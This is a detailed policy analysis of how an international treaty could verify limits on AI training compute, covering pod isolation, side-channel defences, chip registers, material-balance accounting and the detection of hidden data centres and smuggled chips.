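Rewiring and new adapters work only if data can't leave a pod except through the links that inspectors know about. A state might try to hide a radio in a server or send signals through power lines or cooling pipes. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes metal enclosures around groups of eight racks, along with electrical filters, jamming, sensors and unannounced inspections.

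MIRI aims for these defences to limit hidden traffic to a few kilobits per second, which would not require blocking every signal. At 5 kilobits per second, a pod would need 150 days to send one compressed set of changes from the Llama example. MIRI estimates that the parts for eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the racks' price. The estimate comes from a three-week survey without a prototype, and it excludes the cost of guards and inspectors.

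An evader could also send parameter changes over the permitted link, disguised as answers to customers. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that records a cryptographic fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors could later ask for the data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility repeat the computation to check that a declared model had produced it. The owner could still hide information in the small variations between repeated computations, but they estimate this at only about 0.1 bits per token. For a pod producing 256,000 tokens per second, that is about 3 KB/s, or one-fortieth of Scher and Thiergart's limit.

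Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway for existing clusters of 100,000 chips or more. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months, with parts costing less than the team's time. They have not yet tested the full design, and the gateway would still need physical monitoring to make sure no traffic bypassed it.

### Eight-chip servers and 72-chip racks

Inspectors could isolate some of the main Nvidia products more easily than others. The table assumes that both types have one unexpected interruption per 50,000 chip-hours, the rate that Cankaya and colleagues calculate from Meta's Llama 3 training.

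| | Eight-chip H100 server | 72-chip Blackwell rack |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 8 H100e | About 180 H100e |
| Time for one unit to perform 10²⁶ operations | About 1,000 years | About 44 years |
| Units needed to finish in 100 days | About 3,600 | About 160 |
| Average time between interruptions | Nearly nine months | Four weeks |

The smaller server is easier to seal because it is a single box, its chips normally use NVLink only with one another, and technicians would seldom need to open it. Inspectors could also check its internal configuration remotely using Nvidia's attestation, which covers all eight accelerators and the four switches between them.

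But an isolated eight-chip server is too small for some models. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, does not fit in the memory of eight H100s at 16-bit precision. Owners would therefore ask for larger pods, and a 128-chip pod would consist of 16 servers joined by ordinary network cables. An evader could join two pods with the same kind of cable, so inspectors would have to trace where each cable went.

In a 72-chip rack, the fast links usually end at the edge of the cabinet, which gives inspectors a clear boundary. MIRI notes that such a rack has enough memory for more than two copies of the largest frontier models. An owner could disconnect the rack from the fast network that links it to others and still use it to serve customers. This would be somewhat less efficient, because companies often use one group of chips to process questions and another to generate answers. Traffic between the two groups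 is heavy, so both would have to fit in the same rack.

A rack would be harder to keep sealed. Its chips need liquid cooling, so pipes must pass through the enclosure, and a fault every four weeks could give the owner frequent reasons to open it. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the rack can keep running after a chip fails. This is simpler in Nvidia's racks, where every chip connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where one failed chip can disrupt the routes between others.

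72-chip racks are easier to isolate if a treaty allows companies to keep running large models. Eight-chip servers would be safer if the parties cared more about preventing training than about preserving the chips' commercial value. A 72-chip rack already has more computing capacity than the pod of 128 H100s in Scher and Thiergart's example, so drafters should define the maximum pod size in H100e, not in number of chips.

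### Comparison with firmware

Firmware and physical limits have different strengths:

| Method | Time until use | Main costs | Access to the site | How a party could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware limit | About a year | Development and audits | Inspections for tampering | Install new signed code |
| Rewiring | Almost at once by unplugging cables; up to two years for special switches | Inspectors and less efficient use of chips | Regular visits and cameras | Reconnect the cables |
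| Replacement adapters in sealed servers | Two to four years | $10 million to $100 million for development, plus the equipment | Installation, visits and cameras | Break the seals and fit ordinary adapters |

Firmware is the least intrusive option because owners can install it themselves and send attestation reports remotely. Rewiring can start sooner where inspectors already have access, and it does not need the manufacturer's cooperation. It would suit Huawei chips if China accepted inspections but Huawei refused to sign a firmware update. Sealed adapters need as much access as rewiring and take longer to develop, but they would make secret changes harder. A treaty could use all three in turn, starting by unplugging cables at the largest sites while engineers developed the firmware and adapters.

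### Undoing the limit

Scher and Thiergart see advantages in a limit that is easy to reverse. The parties could relax it if large training runs became safe, and governments might be more willing to sign a treaty they could leave. Easy reversal would also help a government that changed its mind, and Scher and Thiergart cite the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as an example of such a change.

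By a rough calculation, a party using 100 technicians could reconnect one cable for each of 29,000 H100s in three working days, at five minutes per cable. If it only had to flip the switches on 227 pods, it could finish within hours.

Scher and Thiergart reply that limits built into chips would also weaken over decades, because a state could build its own unregulated chips in that time. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues accept that flexHEGs have the same weakness, because a state that can manufacture chips could gradually leave the agreement by making new ones without the device. This is a good answer for the long term, but it is less convincing for the first few months after a withdrawal, when a state with rewired legacy chips could already be training while a state with well-protected capped chips would still be trying to break them. However, the main alternative for legacy chips is firmware,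 which a state that controls the manufacturer could remove about as quickly as it could rewire the chips.

A treaty could make rewiring slower to reverse by requiring owners to hand over their fast switches and spare cables for the parties to store in another country. A state that left the treaty would then have to buy or make replacements for hundreds of pods. Enclosures that destroy the chips when opened would be a stronger barrier, if engineers could make them reliable enough for owners to accept.

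A commercial firm cannot withdraw from a treaty, so it would have to reconnect its pods in secret, despite cameras and with the help of technicians who might report it. Random checks and a secure perimeter should deter most firms. A state, however, could expel the inspectors. The other parties would know at once, but their time to respond would depend on how many chips the state had kept. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 100 days with 29,000 H100s, but only about ten days with 290,000.

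## Declaring and registering legacy chips

Firmware limits and cable inspections work only on chips that the parties know about, so a treaty needs a list of legacy chips. This list matters more than a list of capped chips would, because a capped chip in a secret building still can't make fast links outside its pod as long as its protection holds, while a hidden legacy chip has no limits.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses two arms control terms for what inspectors must establish. Completeness means that the parties have accounted for every chip that could train a forbidden model. Correctness means that owners use those chips as they declared. On a capped chip, the cap itself partly ensures correct use. Legacy chips have no cap, so correctness depends entirely on checks by inspectors or outside equipment, which can't begin until someone tells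 the inspectors where the chips are.

### Building the register

The procedure has six steps:

1. Define the chips that the treaty covers.
2. Fix a cut-off date, after which manufacturers may sell only capped chips.
3. Collect sales records from manufacturers and customs records from governments.
4. Require a baseline declaration, the first full list of a party's chips, with serial numbers and sites.
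5. Inspect a random sample of the declared chips.
6. Require owners to report every later sale, move or loss.

It would help to collect the sales records before the declarations are due and keep them confidential, because an owner tempted to leave chips out would not know which omissions the inspectors could spot.

Drafters can start from the working definition of an AI chip in the US export controls, which Aarne and Petrie (2025) point to in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*. They think the October 2023 version covered the right chips, because smuggling replaced legal workarounds after that.

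Records are a harder problem for old chips than for new ones. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a directory of chip owners. Inspectors would count chips at the factory, track each one as it changes hands, and record its final owner beside its serial number. Fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023, so the count looks manageable. But nobody tracked legacy chips this way when they were made, so inspectors would have to reconstruct each chip's history from paperwork. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that they compare factory logs, customs and shipping documents, and the purchase records of large users. They would also need the records of server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, since a chip maker's invoices often show only the sale to the server maker.

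Governments could start this work before they agree on a treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts unique identifiers and a chip registry in the first phase of its proposed agreement, before audits and security features.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a sampling procedure for catching tampering that drafters could borrow. Inspectors pick chips at random by their identifiers, and the data centre must produce those exact chips. Suppose a state declares 2 million chips, but 29,000 of them are at a secret site, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. About 205 random checks would give a 95 per cent chance of asking for at least one missing chip. If the 29,000 false entries were spread through a world register of 20 million, about 2,100 checks would give the same chance. Ansari considers physical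 inspection labour-intensive but deployable now, and this number of checks seems feasible.

Sampling from the declared list can't detect omissions, because inspectors can't draw a chip that isn't on it. A competent evader would therefore leave chips off the list rather than give false locations for them, so inspectors would have to check sales records for undeclared chips.

### A census or consolidation

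Aarne and Petrie propose the lighter of two schemes. They would start with a census of existing chips, based on manufacturers' records and any registries governments already have. Owners would keep their chips where they are, and inspectors would make random visits to check that the registered owner still controlled a chip and was obeying the limit on unregistered clusters.

Aarne and Petrie want a low threshold for registration because registering a chip costs little and makes it much easier to bring the chip under stricter rules later. They don't give a figure for the threshold. They expect high coverage because a small number of multinational companies own most of the chips, and export controls already require those companies to keep records. They doubt coverage could be perfect, since a government might make companies falsify their records.

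Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further. They work at MIRI and want to stop progress towards AI that could outperform humans at all mental tasks. Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ in the earlier examples. It applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Article V sets these terms:

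- **Consolidation:** within 120 days, each party must find all its covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities, where other parties can monitor them.
- **Register:** by the same deadline, it must submit the location, type, quantity and interconnects of the chips, with serial numbers where available. It must update the list at least every 90 days.
- **Transfers:** it must give at least 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad. A technical body set up by the treaty must approve the move, and inspectors may watch it.
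- **Smaller sets:** owners may keep these elsewhere, but may not combine them into a covered cluster or rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring.

Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of small clusters would often have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Scher and colleagues chose consolidation because existing chips have weak security, and they see no other feasible way to monitor the chips at present, short of destroying them all. They add that others could disable a state's chips more easily if the chips were in a few known places. That may be an advantage for the treaty, but a government that fears an attack would see it as a reason not to sign.

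| | Aarne and Petrie | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep frontier development within agreed rules | Stop large training runs |
| Registration threshold | Low, but unspecified | More than 16 H100e, or more than 1,280 GB of memory |
| Location of chips | Wherever the owner has them | Declared facilities |
| Checks | Random inspections | Continuous monitoring on site |
| Consumer graphics cards | Probably exempt | Covered if an owner assembles enough of them |
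| Main cost | Inspectors have many sites to visit | Relocation, compensation and permanent monitoring |

The timetable in the draft treaty looks too short for small clusters. Article V allows 120 days for everything, but according to an appendix, the authorities could need up to two years to find all the clusters between 16 and 100 H100e. The first register would therefore be incomplete even if a country declared everything it knew about. The appendix has a more practical schedule, which starts with clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, then covers those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Most chips are in the largest clusters, so most of the stock would be on the register within days. A treaty could adopt those stages as its legal deadlines, which would make it easier to tell a late discovery from a violation.

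The census is probably the better starting point for a link cap alone. It is cheaper, and the parties need its results anyway to decide which chips to move. Consolidation becomes worthwhile when inspectors have to watch cables and switches, which they can't do at thousands of scattered sites. Consolidation might also be temporary. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that retrofits could take only one to two years if the parties were already tracking the chips.

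### Where to set the threshold

Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100s partly because that many chips, running at 8 bits and half their peak speed, would need two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations. A set of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A lower threshold would also be harder to enforce, because smaller clusters are harder to find.

The memory limit matters as much as the computing limit. Nvidia's H20, the slowed-down model for China, has only about 0.15 H100e of computing power, so an owner could collect more than 100 before reaching the computing limit of 16 H100e. But each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so 14 of them exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Without the memory limit, owners could hold many of the 1.5 million H20s that Nvidia sold in groups of 100 without registering them.

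Newer chips reach the threshold with fewer servers. Two eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the limit, while one eight-chip B200 server exceeds it, with about 18 H100e by Parshall's calculation.

Other proposals would let larger clusters go unmonitored. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds in several of them, including *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. Both would require a licence for clusters above a set speed in operations per second. The table converts these speeds into H100s at 16-bit precision and shows how many clusters just under each limit would add up to the 29,000 H100s needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

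| Proposal | Largest cluster without a licence or monitoring | Clusters needed for 29,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | About 1,800 |
| *A Narrow Path* | About 100 H100s | About 290 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | About 1,000 H100s | About 29 |

An evader could manage 29 sites with a small staff, but 1,800 would require a large operation with many chances of discovery. The calculation understates the evader's difficulty because it ignores the efficiency lost when so many sites exchange data over slow links.

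The margin is much smaller under the draft treaty's own ban. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, eight clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in under 100 days if they worked together efficiently. Their definition treats chips that share a workload as one cluster, wherever they are, so this would be a violation, but none of the eight owners would have had to register anything beforehand. The definition also joins chips in different servers if their combined links exceed 25 gigabits per second. Parshall calls that condition unenforceable at the time of sale and thinks it would do little to hinder an evader, except at the smallest cluster sizes.

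### Consumer graphics cards

Gaming cards complicate any definition based on performance. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has about a third of an H100's computing capacity, so roughly 48 of them would exceed the draft treaty's threshold. Scher and colleagues count any hardware that an owner could effectively repurpose for AI, but only when someone has gathered enough of it. They deliberately avoid a sharp line between AI chips and other chips.

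Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer cards. They expect data-centre inspections and intelligence agencies to notice if a state or large company used such cards in bulk, and they note that large companies already avoid doing so for legal and practical reasons. Governments could also ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary customers. Recalling the cards already in people's homes would be impractical, so strict rules on new ones would achieve little.

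Their further claim, that there are probably too few consumer cards for a dangerous stockpile, depends on what the treaty forbids. It is reasonable if the treaty aims to govern frontier development, which uses hundreds of thousands of the best chips. It is weaker if the treaty sets a fixed limit, because about 87,000 RTX 4090s would match the capacity of 29,000 H100s, and Nvidia sells millions of gaming cards a year. The cards lack NVLink, but their ordinary server connection is about 60 times as fast as the one gigabyte per second proposed for traffic between pods.

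Exempting individual owners from declaration, such as a household with two gaming computers, seems right. Exempting gaming cards themselves would be a mistake, because a company with 5,000 of them in a warehouse should have to register them like any other cluster.

### The material balance

Nuclear inspectors compare the material a country should have with the material they can find. A chip treaty could use the same kind of account:

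Chips unaccounted for = chips produced − verified destruction − chips declared

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures, almost certainly in H100e, that allow a trial calculation. Of 20.2 million produced, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China in general, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The table assumes that each group declares everything it has and that inspectors have not yet verified any destruction.

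| Who has declared | Declared (millions of H100e) | Unaccounted for (millions of H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 20.2 |
| Owners that Epoch AI has traced | 15.7 | 4.5 |
| Those owners and China | 16.8 | 3.4 |
| Every owner likely to be traceable | About 19 | About 1 |

The last row follows Koopmanschap and Barten, who expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips. That is enough for about 34 runs of 10²⁶ operations, each lasting 100 days. Most of these chips may belong to ordinary businesses that Epoch AI couldn't identify from public sources, so the figure is an upper bound on hidden clusters rather than an estimate.

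Better tracing would reduce the remainder, but it would not correct an error in the production figure. If the parties know world production only to within 1 per cent, an account of 20 million H100e can appear to balance while 200,000 are missing. The missing 200,000 would be enough for nearly seven of the 10²⁶-operation runs considered earlier, or about 690 runs at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. The stock had grown to roughly 31 million H100e by mid-2026, and 1 per cent of that is 310,000.

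The parties can do much better by matching serial numbers instead of totals. Nuclear inspectors have to weigh and measure much of their material, which always leaves some error, but chips are separate objects. Inspectors could take each manufacturer's list of serial numbers and cross off every chip that an owner had declared or that they had seen destroyed. This would leave a list of specific chips rather than a statistical gap, and investigators could ask each chip's known first buyer where it went.

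Many of the missing chips would have innocent explanations. If owners threw away 2 per cent of 20 million chips before the treaty, 400,000 would be missing without any violation. An evader could claim that its hidden chips were among them. The draft treaty treats broken chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction, but inspectors can't certify the destruction of chips scrapped in 2024. Drafters might have inspectors accept old disposal records for up to a set percentage of each owner's purchases and investigate any owner who claimed more.

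The parties would also need a separate account for each country, with imports added and exports subtracted. This would help expose smuggling. If the United States recorded exporting 10,000 chips to a country that recorded importing only 6,000, inspectors would know which shipments to investigate. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling into China, 660,000 H100e, suggests they would find many such gaps. The first sale of a smuggled chip was usually legal, so the chip may appear in the world total under a buyer who no longer has it.

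Matching serial numbers could work very well against a commercial firm, which can't change its supplier's records and would have to explain each missing chip. But a state with its own chip maker could alter the production figure itself. If Huawei had made 1.5 times as many chips as outsiders estimate, about 350,000 H100e would be missing from the count. Inspectors would have to check such a chip maker's output by examining its factories and its purchases of parts such as memory.

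### Cut-off dates and stockpiling

The cut-off date should determine which chips manufacturers may sell without a cap, but owners should have to declare chips regardless of when they bought them. If they had to declare only chips bought after that date, they could leave out the entire legacy stock.

A late date makes the stock larger even without hoarding. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the stock rises by about 8 per cent a month, and it would grow by 35 per cent during the draft treaty's 120-day registration period. Inspectors therefore have to watch new production from the first day, while owners are still counting their old chips. Article VI of the draft requires tracking of new chips from the factory until owners install them in declared facilities, and stops production at any factory where such tracking isn't possible. It also lets the treaty's governing council limit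 yearly production, partly to prevent stockpiling.

These rules don't affect what buyers do before the treaty takes effect. A company that expected the treaty could order extra chips, or divide 100,000 H100s into 6,250 sets of 16, each too small to register. The draft forbids parties from breaking up clusters to evade the definition, but that obligation begins only when the treaty takes effect.

Drafters could respond with a second, earlier date, set before the negotiations became public. Owners would have to declare every chip that was in a covered cluster on that date and every chip bought since, no matter how small a set it was in now. Inspectors could then compare each buyer's recent orders with its earlier ones and begin with the buyers whose orders had risen most. The parties could also refuse compensation for chips bought after the earlier date. This would discourage companies from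 rushing to buy, because they want a return on their money. But a state preparing to cheat would not mind losing the compensation, and it might buy through companies with no visible connection to the government.

### Mixed clusters, resale and rented chips

Many owners will install capped chips beside their old ones. The draft treaty's definition counts chips in the same place together, so a single legacy chip in a large hall of capped chips would appear on the register, but the same chip in a storeroom elsewhere would not. This gap is serious if legacy chips can connect capped pods to each other. As few as 160 unrestricted chips, one for each 72-chip Blackwell rack, might connect enough racks for a run of 10²⁶ operations, and ten unregistered sets of 16 H100s would provide that many.

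A threshold based on computing capacity is therefore the wrong test for bridges. A treaty could avoid the problem by forbidding all fast links between capped and legacy chips, but this would force some owners to rebuild working clusters. If it allowed them, it would need to register every data-centre legacy chip individually, including spares. Registration would create more paperwork, but manufacturers already record serial numbers, and Aarne and Petrie expect a registry to be cheap to run.

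A register is most likely to go out of date when chips are resold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines software that searches public records for a buyer's links to restricted organisations. It finds that this works well before a sale but can't monitor the chips afterwards. The treaty would need to require both the buyer and seller to report each sale, and to hold the seller responsible for the chips until the buyer confirmed their arrival.

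The 14-day notice period suits a planned sale but not a repair. At the annual loss of 9 per cent considered earlier, a site with 100,000 chips would lose about 25 a day. If the owner had to wait two weeks before returning each to the manufacturer, about 350 dead chips would be waiting at any time. The owner could tolerate that, but the technical body would have to approve frequent small transfers from every large site. A standing permit for repairs, with a monthly list of serial numbers, would be simpler.

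The owner of rented chips should declare them, because the owner controls the building and the cables. If customers also declared them, the chips would be counted twice. Double-counting OpenAI's rented chips alone would add nearly 1.7 million H100e to the declared total, which could hide the same amount of missing capacity. Comparing serial numbers would reveal the duplication.

The owner's declaration doesn't show who is using the chips. IAPS suggests that cloud companies might compare a customer's stated purpose with public records of its business. Scher and Thiergart describe a simple log in which data-centre operators record the type and size of each job. They warn that a customer could make one large job look like several small ones, and the owner of a single data centre would not see the parts that ran elsewhere. Tenant records can help trace a suspected violation, but they are weak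 evidence that none has occurred.

### Military sites and non-parties

Military and intelligence agencies will resist a register that shows where their computers are. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes this as a trade-off between transparency and security, because the openness that would prove compliance may also make a state less safe. It recommends keeping AI equipment away from sensitive sites where possible, which would reduce the number of disputes.

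The draft treaty covers such sites too, but Article VII allows different methods for them, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states may see unequal treatment as unfair. States have shared similar information in confidence before. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons under a classified agreement attached to the 1991 START I treaty.

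Random sampling could also work without a visit to the secret building. Inspectors would name a chip, the military would bring it to an agreed place within a day or two, and the inspectors would check its identity there. This would show that the state still had the chip, but not which other chips it had been linked to, so inspectors would still need monitoring equipment in the building to confirm a link limit. Exempting military chips would be much worse, because a government could then explain any gap in its account by saying the missing chips were military.

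States outside the treaty won't declare their chips, and the parties should list estimates of those states' holdings separately from chips that are missing. Otherwise a large known stock in one country could distract from a smaller hidden one in another. To limit the growth of non-party stocks, the parties would normally refuse under Article VI to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties, while chip sales between parties would normally go ahead. Companies in non-party states could still rent monitored chips inside the treaty area, though Scher and colleagues would consider banning that too if more pressure were needed.

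Refusing sales does not affect the chips that a non-party already has. If China stayed out, the 1.12 million H100e that Epoch AI attributes to it would go uninspected, along with the smuggled chips and whatever Huawei went on to produce. That known stock alone is enough for 38 runs of 10²⁶ operations, so a register without China would leave the loophole open even if it governed companies in the member states.

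## Finding legacy chips that were not declared

Inspectors can match serial numbers to learn which legacy chips are missing from a register, but not where those chips are. An owner who is hiding chips won't install software that reports their location, so inspectors have to look for the buildings that house them, the electricity they use, the records of their sale and the people who work with them.

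Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They ask how each task changes as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. Monitoring and tracking require more resources but still work, because inspectors already know about the chips. Searching eventually fails, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more ordinary buildings to check.

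### Detection limits by facility size

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how distinctive a site looks from above at three sizes, assuming that its owner does not try to hide it:

| Capacity | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Distinctive from above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Much less |
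| 100 H100e | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | No |

Cooling is the main clue because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square metres, and very few buildings that small have towers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A site with 100 H100e would be harder to spot because it would use the kind of air-conditioning units found in 43 per cent of all US commercial buildings.

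The only direct test of the 10 MW figure is a small one, using a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results would fit a limit of 4 MW equally well. Finding every larger site is also weak evidence if there were few of them. If there were 20, a program that misses one in ten on average would still find them all about 12 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, which does not establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may do better than published research.

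The limit in H100e also depends on the age of the chips, because cooling equipment indicates power use, not computing capacity. Epoch AI often multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.74 to include the rest of the server and the network. With that multiplier, 10 MW of equipment could provide about 4,600 H100e with A100s, 8,200 with H100s, or 12,000 with Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks. The longer manufacturers keep selling uncapped chips, the more computing capacity a site can have before satellites are likely to reveal it.

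Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one in a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. It concludes that satellite images work well for following construction but poorly for finding unknown sites, since even a very large data centre may look too generic to identify without a location to start from. If a country had a million large buildings and a program wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would also have to rule out 1,000 false alarms.

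Epoch AI's map of data centres shows how much a persistent search can find when most owners are not hiding. An earlier version, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, covered 15 per cent of the world's AI chips. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46 per cent of computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. But most of the sites are in the United States, and Epoch AI found them with the help of news reports, company statements and building permits. It warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could together account for a significant amount of missing capacity. Its researchers also found that cooling equipment does not always reveal a data centre. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips.

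If the owner is hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors cannot rule out a stock of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They did not investigate concealment in depth and describe the range as very uncertain. For comparison, the world's leading data centres had only about 100,000 H100e in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI.

### Other methods and the cooperation they need

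Inspectors would combine satellite images with other evidence, but a government that is hiding a site can refuse to provide much of it.

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Sites above about 10 MW | Show only the outside of a building | Nobody's |
| Aircraft and drones | The same features in finer detail | Also show only the outside | The state that controls the airspace |
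| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | Many other businesses have the same pattern | Electricity companies |
| Sales and customs records | Who bought the chips | Often do not identify the building | Manufacturers, traders and customs agencies |
| Ground sensors | Vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals, even from underground | Can confirm a suspicion but not search a country | Whoever controls the nearby land |
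| Intelligence agencies | Potentially a site of any size | Unpredictable, and other parties may be unable to check the findings | Usually nobody's |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Potentially a site of any size | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are | Staff, and for interviews the host government |

Electricity records can reveal a data centre because it uses power at a steady rate day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. However, smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also use power this way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites. Inspectors could visit that many places, since thirteen teams each checking two sites a week would cover 1,325 in a year. At 100 kW, there are 10,000 to 30,000 known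 data centres and millions of ordinary businesses that use about as much power. Inspectors would therefore need another reason to suspect a particular building.

Satellite images and electricity records complement each other, because a site that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of power. If each method missed half of all hidden sites and the misses were unrelated, the two together would miss a quarter. Combining them helps most against a commercial firm, because its government can order the electricity company, the landlord and the chip supplier to hand over their records, whereas a state hiding its own site may control all three.

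Sales records can narrow the material balance to about a million H100e without a known owner, but errors in the records can be just as large. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed around 1 million H100e from its estimates because it had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips a second time under "Other" owners.

People may reveal sites that are too small for satellites to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, and satellite images only as a supplement. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so governments could set them up early. They are more likely to succeed when more people know about the violation. If each person independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, a project with 200 staff would have an 87 per cent chance of exposure, while one with 20 would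 have an 18 per cent chance. A state could reduce its chance of exposure by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families, whereas a company's employees can usually resign and go to the authorities.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) relies heavily on people to expose the smallest sites. It considers a forbidden training run spread over the internet among sites that are each below the draft treaty's registration threshold of 16 H100e. In simulations, the treaty's additional limit on memory nearly doubled the cost of a frontier-scale run and required five times as many sites. Such a run would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would visit each one. MIRI expects that whistleblowers, the initial collection of chips into declared facilities, and challenge inspections (visits to places that another party finds suspicious) would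 very probably expose the network. This is persuasive for a frontier-scale run, but much less so for a run just above the treaty's own limit of 10²⁴ operations, because eight such sites might be enough for that.

### Which forbidden runs a search could find

Whether a detection limit of 10,000 H100e is low enough depends on the size of the run the treaty forbids. The figures in the table are for an evader who uses H100s in a single building for 100 days.

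| Limit on training (operations) | Where the limit comes from | H100s needed | Power | Would a search find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | 290 | 0.3 MW | Unlikely without a tip-off |
| 10²⁵ | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 2,900 | 3 MW | Doubtful |
| 10²⁶ | The revoked US order's reporting threshold | 29,000 | 29 MW | Probably, unless the owner conceals it |
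| 10²⁷ | *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 290,000 | 290 MW | Very probably, even if the owner tries to conceal it |

Detection is therefore weakest under the strictest treaties. A limit of 10²⁴ operations gives the most protection against dangerous models, but violating it takes so few chips that inspectors would have to prevent chips from going missing rather than rely on finding them later.

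The results for larger runs are less certain because an evader could use fewer chips for longer. Over a year, 10²⁶ operations would need only 8,000 H100s, which is below the satellite limit. 10²⁷ operations would need 80,000, which is within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out. The satellite limit also applies to each building, not to the run as a whole. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres, partly because distributed training can make many data centres work as one.

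Some undeclared chips might be inside declared data centres. Satellite images could expose a large excess, because Epoch AI can estimate the power of a site's computing equipment from its cooling units to within a factor of 1.4 about 80 per cent of the time. A site with cooling for twice its declared chips would stand out, but inspectors would have to go in and count the chips to find an excess of 10 per cent.

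### Chip smuggling as a test of tracking

US export controls provide the best evidence of how well governments can now track AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the source of the estimate that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China, combines two calculations. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100e had gone missing or been diverted by the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that investigators had detected about a quarter of all diversion, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, and gets a median of about 530,000 H100e. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely sales and gets about 700,000 H100e.

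The assumed detection rate is the weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate. It comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at a similar rate. An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025) of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 is close to Epoch AI's 169,000, but it is not independent confirmation because Epoch AI based its grey-market calculation on the CNAS model.

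Investigators seem best at finding very large diversions. Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the capacity in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A treaty register would make that comparison routine, but it would not show where the other 50,000 chips went. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them reached China.

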